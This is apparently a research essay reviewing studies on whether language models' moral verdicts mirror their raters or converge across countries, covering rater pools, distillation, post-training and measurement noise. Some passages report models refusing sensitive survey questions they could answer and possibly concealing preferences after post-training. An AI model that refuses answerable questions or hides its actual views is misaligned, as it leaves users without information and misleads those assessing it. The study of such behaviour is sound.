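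| Country | Original Llama | After imitation | After imitation and DPO | With explanations (PALMs) | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.502 | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.787 |
| India | 0.475 | 0.680 | 0.710 | 0.722 | 0.717 |
| Brazil | 0.492 | 0.670 | 0.700 | 0.708 | 0.726 |
| France | 0.428 | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.681 |
| Italy | 0.452 | 0.690 | 0.720 | 0.771 | 0.754 |

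All five versions fit their country's moral answers far better than the original model did, and most of the improvement came from imitation. Gemini did about as well without any such training, and better for Brazil and France.

These scores don't establish that the Indian version mirrors Indians or that the American version mirrors Americans. People in nearly every country say, for example, that taking a bribe is never justifiable, and a version could raise its score a lot by learning answers that all five countries share. We could say that the Indian version mirrors Indians only if it fit them better than the American version did. Dey and colleagues compared each version with its own country's people, so we can't tell from their scores whether the five versions gave the same verdict on any particular question.

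The moral learning also seems to have been narrow. Dey and colleagues tested the country versions on a benchmark that includes choices from the Moral Machine, the online game about crashing cars. A score of 100 means perfectly reproducing people's answers, and 0 means doing no better than random guessing. Averaged over countries, the original Llama scored −31.8 and the country versions −12.3, so the training helped, but the models still predicted people's choices worse than random guessing would.

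### Learning from posts and survey answers

Some researchers train models on text written by members of a group instead of on ratings. OpinionGPT is a small model with separate add-ons trained on Reddit forums where people answer questions about their own group, such as AskAGerman. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested ten of the resulting versions, including German, American, Latin American, Middle Eastern, liberal and conservative ones. They asked each version 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times and compared the answers with those of the real group.

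All ten versions were closer to their group than the original model was. On most topics they also did at least as well as the original model when it was told to answer as a member of the group. The exception was ethical values, where this role-play came closer to people's real answers than training on the group's posts did. The Middle Eastern version was among the poorer fits, possibly because Reddit contains little from the region. Reddit's users are mostly young and write mainly in English, so a version that fits the posts well may still not represent the population.

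Williams and colleagues also tested whether the versions had learned how a group's opinions are related. If groups that value family highly also tend to respect authority, for example, answers to those two questions are correlated across groups. The researchers calculated this correlation for every pair of questions, once for people and once for the models, and measured how similar the two sets of correlations were. The similarity between two random halves of the human respondents was 0.999, but the similarity to people was only 0.090 for OpinionGPT and 0.158 for role-play. So the versions had moved towards their groups on single questions without learning much about how the answers are related. This matters for held-out items because a model that has learned only separate opinions has nothing to apply to a new question.

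Other teams have trained models directly on survey answers. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) made German and Mexican versions of six models by training them on paraphrased World Values Survey questions, paired with answers typical of each country. They tested these versions on four questions held out of training, about happiness, political ideology, attendance at religious services and trust in other people, so the test did not cover moral verdicts.

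Their score combines three measures, each between 0 and 1. Accuracy is how close the model's answers come to those of each demographic group, such as employed, married women of a certain age in Mexico. Adaptability is whether the groups differ from one another by the right amount, and structure is whether the right groups differ. The overall score is

fidelity = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3),

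so a model that does very badly on one measure can't make up for it on the others. With accuracy of 0.83, adaptability of 0.6 and structure of 0.06, for example, it scores only 0.31.

Training for a country lowered this score slightly more often than it raised it. The German training raised it in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23, with an average change of −0.024. The Mexican training raised it in 19 and lowered it in 23, with an average change of −0.014. When the models answered in full sentences or words of their own choosing, the Mexican versions moved towards the average Mexican answer by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the German versions moved away from the average German answer by 0.087.

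These results also give reason for caution about scores like those for PALMs. Da Silva's team compared the models with a predictor that ignored demographics and gave every group the same average answer. This predictor was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 cases. A model can therefore score high for fit while capturing almost nothing about how groups differ. Across those cases, the models' median accuracy was 0.83, but their median structure score was 0.06.

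Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found that training can even remove differences a model already had. They trained six models on survey answers from people in 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China, Bolivia and the United States, then had each model answer as various people from each country. Training brought the models' answers closer to those of the real people by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

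The researchers also measured how much a model's answers differed when it played people from different countries. On a ten-point question, answers of 1 and 10 differ by 100%, and answers of 5 and 6 by 11%. Real people from different countries scored 37.9 out of 100. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training, and between 0.5 and 10.6 afterwards. They had learned to give the most common answers almost regardless of whom they were playing. Real respondents' answers covered an average of 3.61 options per question, while the trained models' answers covered little more than one.

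Zhang and colleagues did change the pool in one comparison. They trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian respondents, and its answers varied just as little between countries. In the most extreme case, a version of Gemma-2 scored 0.5, meaning it gave nearly identical answers when responding as a Nigerian and as a New Zealander. The model had stopped distinguishing between cultures, but someone who saw only those answers might mistake this for agreement across cultures.

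Training on one group's answers can also worsen a model's fit with another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, further trained a Polish model, Bielik, on the survey answers of the five demographic groups it had fitted worst, and its fit with all five improved. The worst-fitted groups were elderly Americans before the training and elderly Chinese people afterwards. The model's opinions evidently depended on whose answers it had learned, as mirroring predicts, although these were general survey opinions, not specifically moral verdicts.

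### How close the experiments come

| Study | What differed between versions | What stayed the same | What the researchers measured | Pools outside the WEIRD group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Raters' gender, politics or ethnicity | Base model, set of exchanges, number of ratings, method | Toxicity and emotional awareness | None |
| Sana and colleagues | Which raters counted, and how much | Base model, method, number of updates | Fit with principles chosen by Americans | No separate pool |
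| Dey and colleagues | Raters' country | Base model, method, language | Fit with the version's own country, including on 23 moral questions | India and Brazil |
| Williams and colleagues | The group that wrote the training text | Base model | Fit with the version's own group, including on ethical values | Latin America and the Middle East |
| da Silva and colleagues | The country whose survey answers the model learned | Base model, training settings | Happiness, ideology, religious attendance and trust | Mexico |
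| Zhang and colleagues | Whether training included Americans and Australians | Base model, training settings | Fit with 14 countries, and differences between them | Several, mixed together |

None of these studies trains versions of a model on WEIRD and non-WEIRD pools and then compares the versions' moral verdicts on contested questions held out of training. PALMs has most of what this comparison needs, including Indian and American versions and moral questions from outside the training data. Dey and colleagues have released their data and code, so another team could put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers.

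### Failed learning can look like invariance

If two versions of a model differ and each leans towards its own raters, mirroring is the natural explanation, because whether a response is cruel doesn't depend on whether women or men rated the training data. The evidence for mirroring is therefore fairly good, but it is mostly about tone and opinion. The shifts are also small enough that two versions could differ measurably and still give the same verdict on most questions.

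Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose the German and Indian copies both give the verdict that the daughter may not refuse to house her father. If the base model already gave that verdict and neither set of ratings changed it, the copies agree because they started from the same model. Their agreement is then no evidence against mirroring, because they learned nothing from their raters about such cases.

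Ordinary training decisions can produce this result. Ali and colleagues tried several ways of handling disagreement among the same raters. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, while training only on responses all raters agreed on lowered it by 0.039, partly because this left fewer examples. The algorithm also mattered. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and another algorithm, GRPO, lowered it by 0.020. A company that made the less effective choices could find its two copies nearly identical and conclude that their verdicts didn't depend on the raters, when a different setting would have made the copies differ more.

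Model size can matter too. In the PRISM experiment, the gap between the versions with weighted and unweighted raters was twice as large for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion (0.076 against 0.038 on the researchers' ranking score). If the same pattern holds for moral verdicts, a test on small models would understate how much verdicts depend on the raters.

As a precaution, Sana and colleagues measured how much each version had changed during training. The versions for the panel and the American sample had changed more than the other two, so the team retrained those two for fewer steps until the amounts matched. The order of the versions stayed the same and the gaps shrank only slightly, so it is unlikely that the panel's version ranked first just because it had learned more.

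But a model can change a lot without learning what its raters think. This happened with the German versions that moved away from German opinion and with the models that gave everyone the majority answer. Dey and colleagues similarly found that training a model on some of a population's opinions did not teach it their moral views. As a comparison for PALMs, they tested CultureLLM, which was trained on World Values Survey answers to questions other than the 23 moral ones. It fitted people's answers to the moral questions worse than the original Llama did in all five countries, scoring between 0.400 and 0.430.

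Before we count agreement as invariance, we need evidence that each copy has learned from its own raters. The company could set aside some questions on which Germans and Indians differ, then check that the German copy predicts German answers better than the Indian copy does, and that the Indian copy is better at predicting Indian answers. If both copies pass and still agree about the father, against the view of one of their own pools, that agreement needs an explanation other than failed training. If they fail, we can learn almost nothing about moral insight from their agreement.

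The questions in this check need to be close to the contested one. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the versions trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings differed in toxicity but not significantly in emotional awareness, while the liberal and conservative versions differed in emotional awareness but not in toxicity. Similarly, copies that had clearly learned Germans' and Indians' views on chastity might have learned nothing about their views on what a daughter owes her father. Questions about housing a widowed aunt or an unemployed brother would be a better check.

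## Why do models from different countries give similar moral verdicts?

Chinese and American models answer many moral questions alike. Agreement between models from different companies and countries is harder to dismiss than agreement between copies of one model, which may agree only because they started out the same. Different people wrote the rules and rated the answers for each company's models. But the answers that Chinese and American models share are closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion, and the models have more training in common than their countries of origin suggest.

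### Twenty models and two populations

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten models made in China and ten made in the United States. The surveys were the MFQ-2 and a set of 19 WVS questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Each model took each survey 20 times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They compared these averages with MFQ-2 answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants, and WVS answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans. There was some reason to expect the two groups of models to differ, since the Chinese government requires models made in China to embed socialist values.

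To compare a model with a person, the researchers first standardised each one's ratings, so that every set of ratings had an average of 0 and the same spread. They then calculated the cosine similarity,

similarity = (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ) / (√(x₁² + … + xₙ²) × √(y₁² + … + yₙ²)),

where each *x* is one of the person's standardised ratings and each *y* is the model's rating of the same item. The result is 1 if the two patterns match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a person rates divorce, abortion and bribery 5, 4 and 1 out of 10, and a model rates them 9, 8 and 5. Their similarity is 1, although the person thinks bribery is never justifiable and the model puts it in the middle of the scale. A high similarity therefore means that the model and the person see the same acts as relatively better or worse, and they could still give different verdicts on any one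 act.

On the WVS questions, the models' similarity to an American participant was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to a Chinese participant. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. These figures come from 15 models, because five others refused to answer some of the questions. On the MFQ-2, the gap was about 0.18, and there was no evidence that it depended on where a model was made.

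A few topics account for much of the gap. On the MFQ-2, models and Americans gave high ratings to statements about care, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. On the WVS, models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. The Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American models, which is the opposite of what would be expected if they mirrored Chinese opinion.

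Haslett and colleagues also gave the surveys in both languages and told the models they were Chinese or American. Matching the language to the participants raised similarity by 0.042 on the WVS, and matching the nationality raised it by 0.038. Both effects were below 0.02 on the MFQ-2.

On the MFQ-2, the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, possibly because the Chinese participants differed more among themselves than the Americans did. So a set of answers can look American by this measure without any American influence. But the gap in similarity was much larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average.

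These results conflict with the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which found Chinese models more collectivist than American ones. But that study compared only two models from each country, and according to Haslett and colleagues, its only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, who stood in for Westerners.

If the models track moral truth, that would explain why they agree with each other, but it doesn't predict that they will agree with Americans in particular. A defender of tracking could reply that Americans are closer to the truth about hitting children or about homosexuality. That may be so, but the defender needs some other argument for it, because whether the models' agreement reflects moral truth is what's in dispute. If the cause is a shared source dominated by English text and American methods, the models would lean toward American views whether or not those views were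 right.

In a study of two countries, the label "American" also means only that the United States is a closer match than the other country. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared one American model, Claude Sonnet 4, with people in 90 countries on 55 WVS questions chosen because countries disagree about them. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th (0.77), and Pakistan and Libya were last (0.29 and 0.28).

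On most of the questions, Claude's answer was also more extreme than the average answer in any country. This doesn't clearly favour tracking, because Pourdavood compared a single respondent with national averages, and a model that only mirrored people could also give answers more extreme than those averages. If a quarter of Swedes answer 10, a quarter 9 and the rest 7, the Swedish average is 8.25, so a model that always answers 10 is above the average but still agrees with a quarter of Swedes.

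### Shared text and borrowed answers

The companies do not publish their training data, so Haslett and colleagues could only suggest causes. The first is overlap in the training text. They cite an estimate from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that about half the text on the web is in English. A company in any country that needs as much text as it can get will use a lot of that English text. A Chinese base model will therefore have been trained on many of the same arguments about parents, sex and punishment as an American one.

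*One Model, Many Morals* tested 13 models in six languages and traced more than 26,000 of their responses back to training text. Only about 3% of the wording matched directly, which suggests that the models weren't simply reciting what they had read. The matching sources varied a good deal with the language of the response, but the model that the researchers examined most closely reasoned similarly across languages, appealing most often to good consequences in every language except Hindi. If the same is true of other models, shared text influences their verdicts through general habits of reasoning, which would remain even after filtering duplicate passages out of two companies' data.

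A company can also train its model on the answers of another company's model. This practice, called distillation, can cheaply make a small model nearly as good as a large one, and the small model may pick up the large one's values along with its skills. Haslett and colleagues mention OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of GPT models, and anecdotes of DeepSeek's model identifying itself as GPT-4. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek's model agrees with GPT partly because it learned from GPT's answers. But distillation explains only how values spread between models, not how the first model got its values.

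### Similar post-training

Developers in both countries post-train their models to be helpful and harmless. Training a model to avoid harm should raise its ratings for care on the MFQ-2, moving its answers closer to American ones and further from Chinese ones. Haslett and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the WVS results. They point out that where it does, the developers have already decided what counts as harm. For example, people who think smacking teaches children discipline would not call a model harmful for saying so.

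Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written constitution, a list of principles that the model uses to assess and revise its responses. Pourdavood suggests that a constitution written within the culture that dominates the training text could entrench that culture's values instead of correcting them. The study can't separate the constitution's influence from that of the training text, because it has no version of Claude trained without the constitution. It does show that the values are hard for users to shift. When users said they were writing from one of 12 countries, including Egypt, India and Japan, Claude changed its tone but not its position.

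Post-training can also keep a model from giving local answers it could otherwise give. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine were on topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality. Post-trained models refused these 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for harmless questions about family or preferences. The largest difference, 37.6 percentage points, was in a model built for Arabic.

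At the moment a model began a refusal, the researchers read off the probability it gave to each possible answer, which showed what it would have said if it had answered. They scored closeness to real people as

closeness = 1 − |model's answer − people's average answer| / (highest option − lowest option).

On the sensitive questions, withheld answers scored 0.718 and freely given answers scored 0.690. The difference is small, and models may have refused most often on questions where public opinion is easy to predict. But withheld answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 post-trained models. Models readily answered questions about gender equality, however, and their answers were far from local opinion, so post-training was probably not hiding anything there.

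These comparisons involve finished models, which differ in many ways. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, controlled the training themselves. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions, one expressing a cultural value such as individualism and the other its opposite. They then trained copies of three models to always favour one side. Very early in training, the copies already chose that side on nearly every new question, even those about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

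With more training, the copies also became worse at taking the other side when told to, usually because they could no longer recognise which action expressed the other value. Much less often, it was because they refused. So if companies in two countries train their models towards the same side of a moral disagreement, the models may agree on questions that nobody at either company thought about, and each may become less able to represent the people who disagree.

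The companies need not intend any of this, because training can turn a slight preference into a firm verdict. Dierking and colleagues give the standard formula for the model that results when a developer maximises reward with a penalty for drifting from the base model:

new probability of a response ∝ base probability × e^(βr),

where *r* is the reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the base model gives two verdicts equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the first. By the formula for reward models, the first verdict's lead in *r* is about 0.2. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first verdict 55% of the time, as the raters would. With β = 10 it does so 88% of the time, and with β = 20, 98%. If 55% of Chinese raters and 65% of American raters lean the same way, two models trained like this could agree almost always, although the people who rated them disagreed a great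 deal.

Deployed models show the same kind of exaggeration. MINT Lab describes a study by Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) that tested 52 models on the Moral Machine's crashes. Preferences that changed a character's chance of survival by about 60 percentage points when people chose changed it by more than 90 points when GPT-4 chose. Such exaggeration could also explain why Claude holds positions more extreme than any country's average.

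### Raters can only choose from what they see

The best evidence for a shared source comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which compared what people want from a chatbot with what chatbots offer. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and four candidate responses to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's ordinary answer. For most prompts, the opposite values were the ends of an axis on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map, either traditional and secular-rational or survival and self-expression.

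The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in samples representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts in their own language and chose the response they liked best. A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-minded. A person's position on each axis was the average of their scores. In every country most people were near the middle, but many were well towards one end, and a substantial number held each of the four combinations of values.

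The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and scored the responses in the same way, with GPT-4o as the judge. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers took the lowest score that any model reached on each axis and found that only 41% of the people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-minded than every model, or both. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-minded responses.

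Companies usually generate candidate responses independently of one another. Only 15% of sets of four responses generated this way contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-minded one, so a traditional rater would usually have had to choose among four responses that were not traditional.

We can see why this matters by splitting the reward for a response into two parts:

r = a × v + b,

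where *v* is 1 if the response expresses the value and 0 if it doesn't, *a* is how much the rater likes that value, and *b* covers everything else, such as clarity and length. If neither A nor B expresses the value, *v* is 0 for both, so r(A) − r(B) = b(A) − b(B), and *a* has dropped out. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. A devout rater with *a* = 3 and an atheist with *a* = −3 would strongly disagree about a response that offered the comfort of faith. But if all four candidates are secular, both raters may pick the clearest one. Their choices would then be identical, and so would two models trained on them. Hiring more raters, or raters from more countries, would not help.

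To test this, Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models on three collections of candidate responses to the prompts in PRISM, the dataset from which Sana and colleagues randomly drew their panel. One Llama model generated the first collection, writing each response independently. The second consisted of PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For the third, the researchers asked the Llama model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. On the everyday prompts, it raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with a survival-minded one from 30% to 53%.

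GPT-4o acted as the rater, always choosing the response that better expressed a target value. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices by several methods, including imitation and DPO, and then had GPT-4o judge whether the trained model or the original expressed the value better. With either set of independently generated responses, including the one from 21 models, the trained models won only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. They won about 70% to 90% of the time when trained on responses from a single model that had been asked for variety.

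Disagreement or carelessness among human raters can't explain the failures, because the simulated rater was the same throughout. GPT-4o was both rater and judge, so the win rates may partly reflect how it identifies a traditional response, but that would affect all three sets alike. The prompts were also everyday requests, and a model's verdicts on moral questions could vary more or less than its responses to these.

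Still, the result changes how we should read the experiments that varied the raters. Sana and colleagues used PRISM's ordinary candidates, so the small differences they found between rater pools may understate what the raters would have taught with more varied candidates. Dey and colleagues had a better chance of finding differences between countries because they trained on Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built with varied candidates. A Chinese company could hire only Chinese raters and still end up with much the same verdicts as other companies if it generated its candidates with a model much like theirs.

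### What changes with the language of the question

Asking a model questions in the local language does not reliably bring its answers closer to local opinion, and can move them further away. Zahraei and colleagues found that asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English made models' answers less like those of people in the countries concerned, by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could not tell whether this reflected weaker cultural understanding in those languages or just weaker language comprehension.

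The language in which a model reasons seems to affect its verdicts more than the language of the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied the two separately in English and Chinese, so that a model might read a dilemma in Chinese and reason about it in English. Across nine models, changing the language of reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, and changing the language of the question shifted them by 3.5. A model given a survey in Chinese may therefore still answer much as it would in English if it reasons in English.

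In *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), Anthropic examined 309,815 real conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages. It labelled the values Claude expressed in each conversation and reduced them to four axes, which together capture 15% of the variation. After adjusting for the topic, the task and the values the user expressed, the largest differences between languages were in warmth and rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic doesn't know why, but suggests that the amount of training data, or the kinds of writing in it, may differ between languages. The differences are mainly in manner, and Claude could give the same verdict warmly or rigorously, for example that the daughter may refuse to house her father.

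In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) studied acts whose rightness may depend on whether public institutions work, such as paying an official informally or evading tax. Six models rated these acts in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. Some versions of the stories stated that the institution had failed, and others left this open. When the versions left it open, ratings varied more between languages than for private dilemmas, such as whether to deceive a friend. When the versions stated the failure, ratings did not clearly vary more than for private dilemmas.

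Powdthavee's explanation is that post-training has taught models to respond uniformly to words associated with corruption, overriding what they learned from each language. A simpler possibility is that stating the failure in the story settles the facts, while leaving it open lets a model assume Danish institutions in Danish and Bangladeshi ones in Bengali. The evidence is tentative either way, because the direct comparison between explicit and open versions was not statistically significant.

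The same study found one clear difference between a Chinese model and Western ones, which was that DeepSeek judged acts involving institutions more strictly than Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok when asked in Mandarin. In random pairs of one DeepSeek rating and one Western rating, the Western rating was more lenient about 16 percentage points more often than the DeepSeek rating was. The difference was much smaller and not significant in English, and there was no significant difference on private dilemmas in Mandarin. Powdthavee attributes this to political content moderation in China, which targets topics such as corruption and civil disobedience. If that is right, a Chinese company can make its model differ from Western ones where it has a reason to, and on private morality it either had no reason or did not try.

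### Where models disagree

Models do not agree about everything. MINT Lab also describes a study in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models more than 10,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists five possible verdicts on these posts: the writer is to blame, the other person is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information.

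The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. Between models it ranged from −0.64 to 0.34. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer and blamed the other person in 86.9%.

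Differences in general severity could produce the same agreement scores that MINT Lab attributes to fundamentally different moral frameworks. If one model always blamed the writer and another never did, they would disagree every time, while chance would predict disagreement about half the time, so alpha would be about −1. Their verdicts would not show what either model thinks makes one case worse than another. Some of the disagreement was also noise, because Llama 2 was inconsistent when asked again (self-agreement of 0.37), though GPT-4 and Claude were consistent (0.85 and 0.89). The models' combined verdicts came close to the human consensus, so their errors on these cases must have partly cancelled out, which errors from a single shared source would not do.

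The models in that study are now old. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five newer ones, three American and two Chinese, for yes-or-no verdicts on 100 scenarios. Alpha was 0.78, and all five models agreed on 79 scenarios. Alpha was only 0.08 on the other 21, partly because Madur picked them out for their disagreement. On average, 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed on these scenarios. A four-to-one split leaves 6 pairs in agreement and a three-to-two split leaves 4, so about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter. When the models reasoned before answering, the average rose to 6.7 pairs, though this increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran.

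Models also behave differently when they must choose between values. In a test reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, twelve leading models faced scenarios in which satisfying one value made it hard to satisfy another. Their behaviour diverged in many cases. The scenarios covered trade-offs that the developers' written guidelines did not settle.

Even when models give the same verdict as people, they may give it for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asked human annotators and models to select the moral principles behind their judgments. The leading models agreed with one another about the principles more than the human annotators did, and only partly agreed with the humans. Their overlap with the humans was lowest for principles of duty, at 0.235 on a scale from 0 (no principles in common) to 1 (exactly the same principles). So the models' common reasons can't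 just be copied from reasons that all people share. They could be better reasons, as we would expect if the models track moral truth, or habits that the models picked up from similar training.

Countries divide sharply over homosexuality and corporal punishment, yet Chinese and American models lean the same way on both. By contrast, Madur notes that moral philosophers already regard most of the 21 disputed scenarios as contested. Models seem to agree most where educated Western opinion is fairly settled, even if the rest of the world disagrees, and to split where that opinion is divided. A shared source made up largely of educated Western writing would produce this pattern. So would tracking moral truth, if educated Western opinion happened to be right where it is settled and the remaining questions were harder. Both explanations predict agreement on the same questions, so the models' agreement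 doesn't favor either one.

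## Can the measurements tell real agreement from noise?

Surveys of language models can detect broad tendencies, such as the lean towards American opinion that Chinese and American models share. They are much less reliable at showing whether two models agree on a given question. A model's answer can change with the wording of the instructions or the order of the options, and some common statistics can indicate close agreement between models that give different verdicts.

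### Repeating and rewording the question

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much models' answers vary when the question stays the same. They took the ten survey questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map and gave them to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They asked each question ten times in identical words, and then with 30 different sets of instructions. All 30 told the model to answer as a human being, but they differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in small details, such as whether the human was an average person or a typical individual.

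For each model and question, the researchers calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers to the repeated question, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 sets of instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. If σ_seed is 0.5 points, σ_prompt is 1 point and σ_culture is 2 points, the ratio is 0.75. When the ratio is above 1, a single answer can't reliably show how the model differs from the average model.

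The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where the researchers could calculate it (42%), and above 2 in 14. It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a bigger model doesn't guarantee steadier answers. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, roughly the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under neutral instructions. A researcher who used a different tone for each model could therefore create a gap of that size, or hide one.

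The broad tendency remained despite all this. Under neutral instructions, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were in its self-expression half. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so they couldn't tell whether the Chinese models would also have been in that half if questioned in Chinese.

The ratio is flawed as a test of agreement because it divides the noise by the spread between models. Suppose the noise totals 0.5 points on each of two questions. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 2 points on the first question and 0.2 points on the second, the ratios are 0.25 and 2.5. The answers are equally steady, and the second ratio is high only because the models agree. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 when describing a model's culture, which could discard the strongest agreement in the data. Agreement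 doesn't explain every high ratio, though. Abortion had the highest median ratio (1.38), yet it was one of the two questions on which the models' usual answers differed most.

A better divisor for comparing the German and Indian copies would be the gap between German and Indian raters. If the raters are 3 points apart and the noise is 0.5, even a single answer from each copy could show whether the copies are as far apart as their raters. Averaging over 30 wordings would also reduce the noise to less than a fifth of that in one answer (1/√30 ≈ 0.18), if the wordings' effects are independent. Averaging may not remove the effect of tone, because the friendly and combative instructions both tended to push models towards self-expression and secular-rational values. The average over many friendly wordings would be very steady but still shifted.

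Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the noise with differences between people, which avoids the problem of dividing by the spread between models. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew surveys. They then made trivial changes to the format, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose people had answered the same questions.

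The answer options offered can also create or remove a disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of countries when they offered four options, each favouring one side. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. Perhaps it has no preference and the forced choice magnified something trivial, or perhaps it has one and post-training led it to avoid saying so. If the German and Indian copies could both answer "it depends" when asked whether the daughter may refuse to house her father, they might agree every time without either giving a verdict.

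### What refusals do to a comparison

A model that always refuses a question can look perfectly consistent, because its response never varies. In the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 sets of instructions, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. The researchers excluded these three cases, leaving 117 of 120.

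But leaving refusals out can inflate agreement, because models tend to refuse the questions that divide people most. Suppose two copies of a model would agree on all ten uncontested questions and on four of ten contested ones, which is 70% agreement. If both refuse the six questions on which they would disagree, the remaining answers show 100% agreement.

Filling the gaps with a neutral answer is worse, because two models that both refuse would then seem to agree exactly. For example, Nguyen and Ahmad tried giving AceGPT-7B the middle answer on national pride. Its position on the map, which then depended partly on an answer it never gave, was closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with none from the Middle East or North Africa nearby.

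Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also raise the noise-to-signal ratio. The researchers first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B sometimes refused to answer the survey's original question, "How important is God". The median ratio was 1.45 with the reworded question and 0.95 with the original. Keeping the original question and reporting refusals separately is safer. If both copies refuse to say whether the daughter must take her father in, they agree about whether to answer, but we learn nothing about their verdicts.

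### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

Human answers can mislead as well. Survey researchers say a set of questions has "measurement invariance", or "measurement equivalence", when it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The second name is less confusing here, because "invariance" could be mistaken for a model's verdict staying the same when its raters change.

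Tests of equivalence usually treat a person's answer to a question as

answer = a + b × v + error,

where *v* is how strongly the person holds the value that the questions are meant to measure, *b* is how much the answer depends on that value, and *a* is the answer expected from someone whose *v* is 0. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* for each question in each country. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* describes three levels of equivalence, each stricter than the one before.

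| Level | What must hold in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Answers to the same questions depend clearly on the value (*b* is well above 0) | No scores yet, but the scale measures something similar |
| Metric | Each question also has the same *b* | How strongly the value is related to other things |
| Scalar | Each question also has the same *a* | Countries' average scores |

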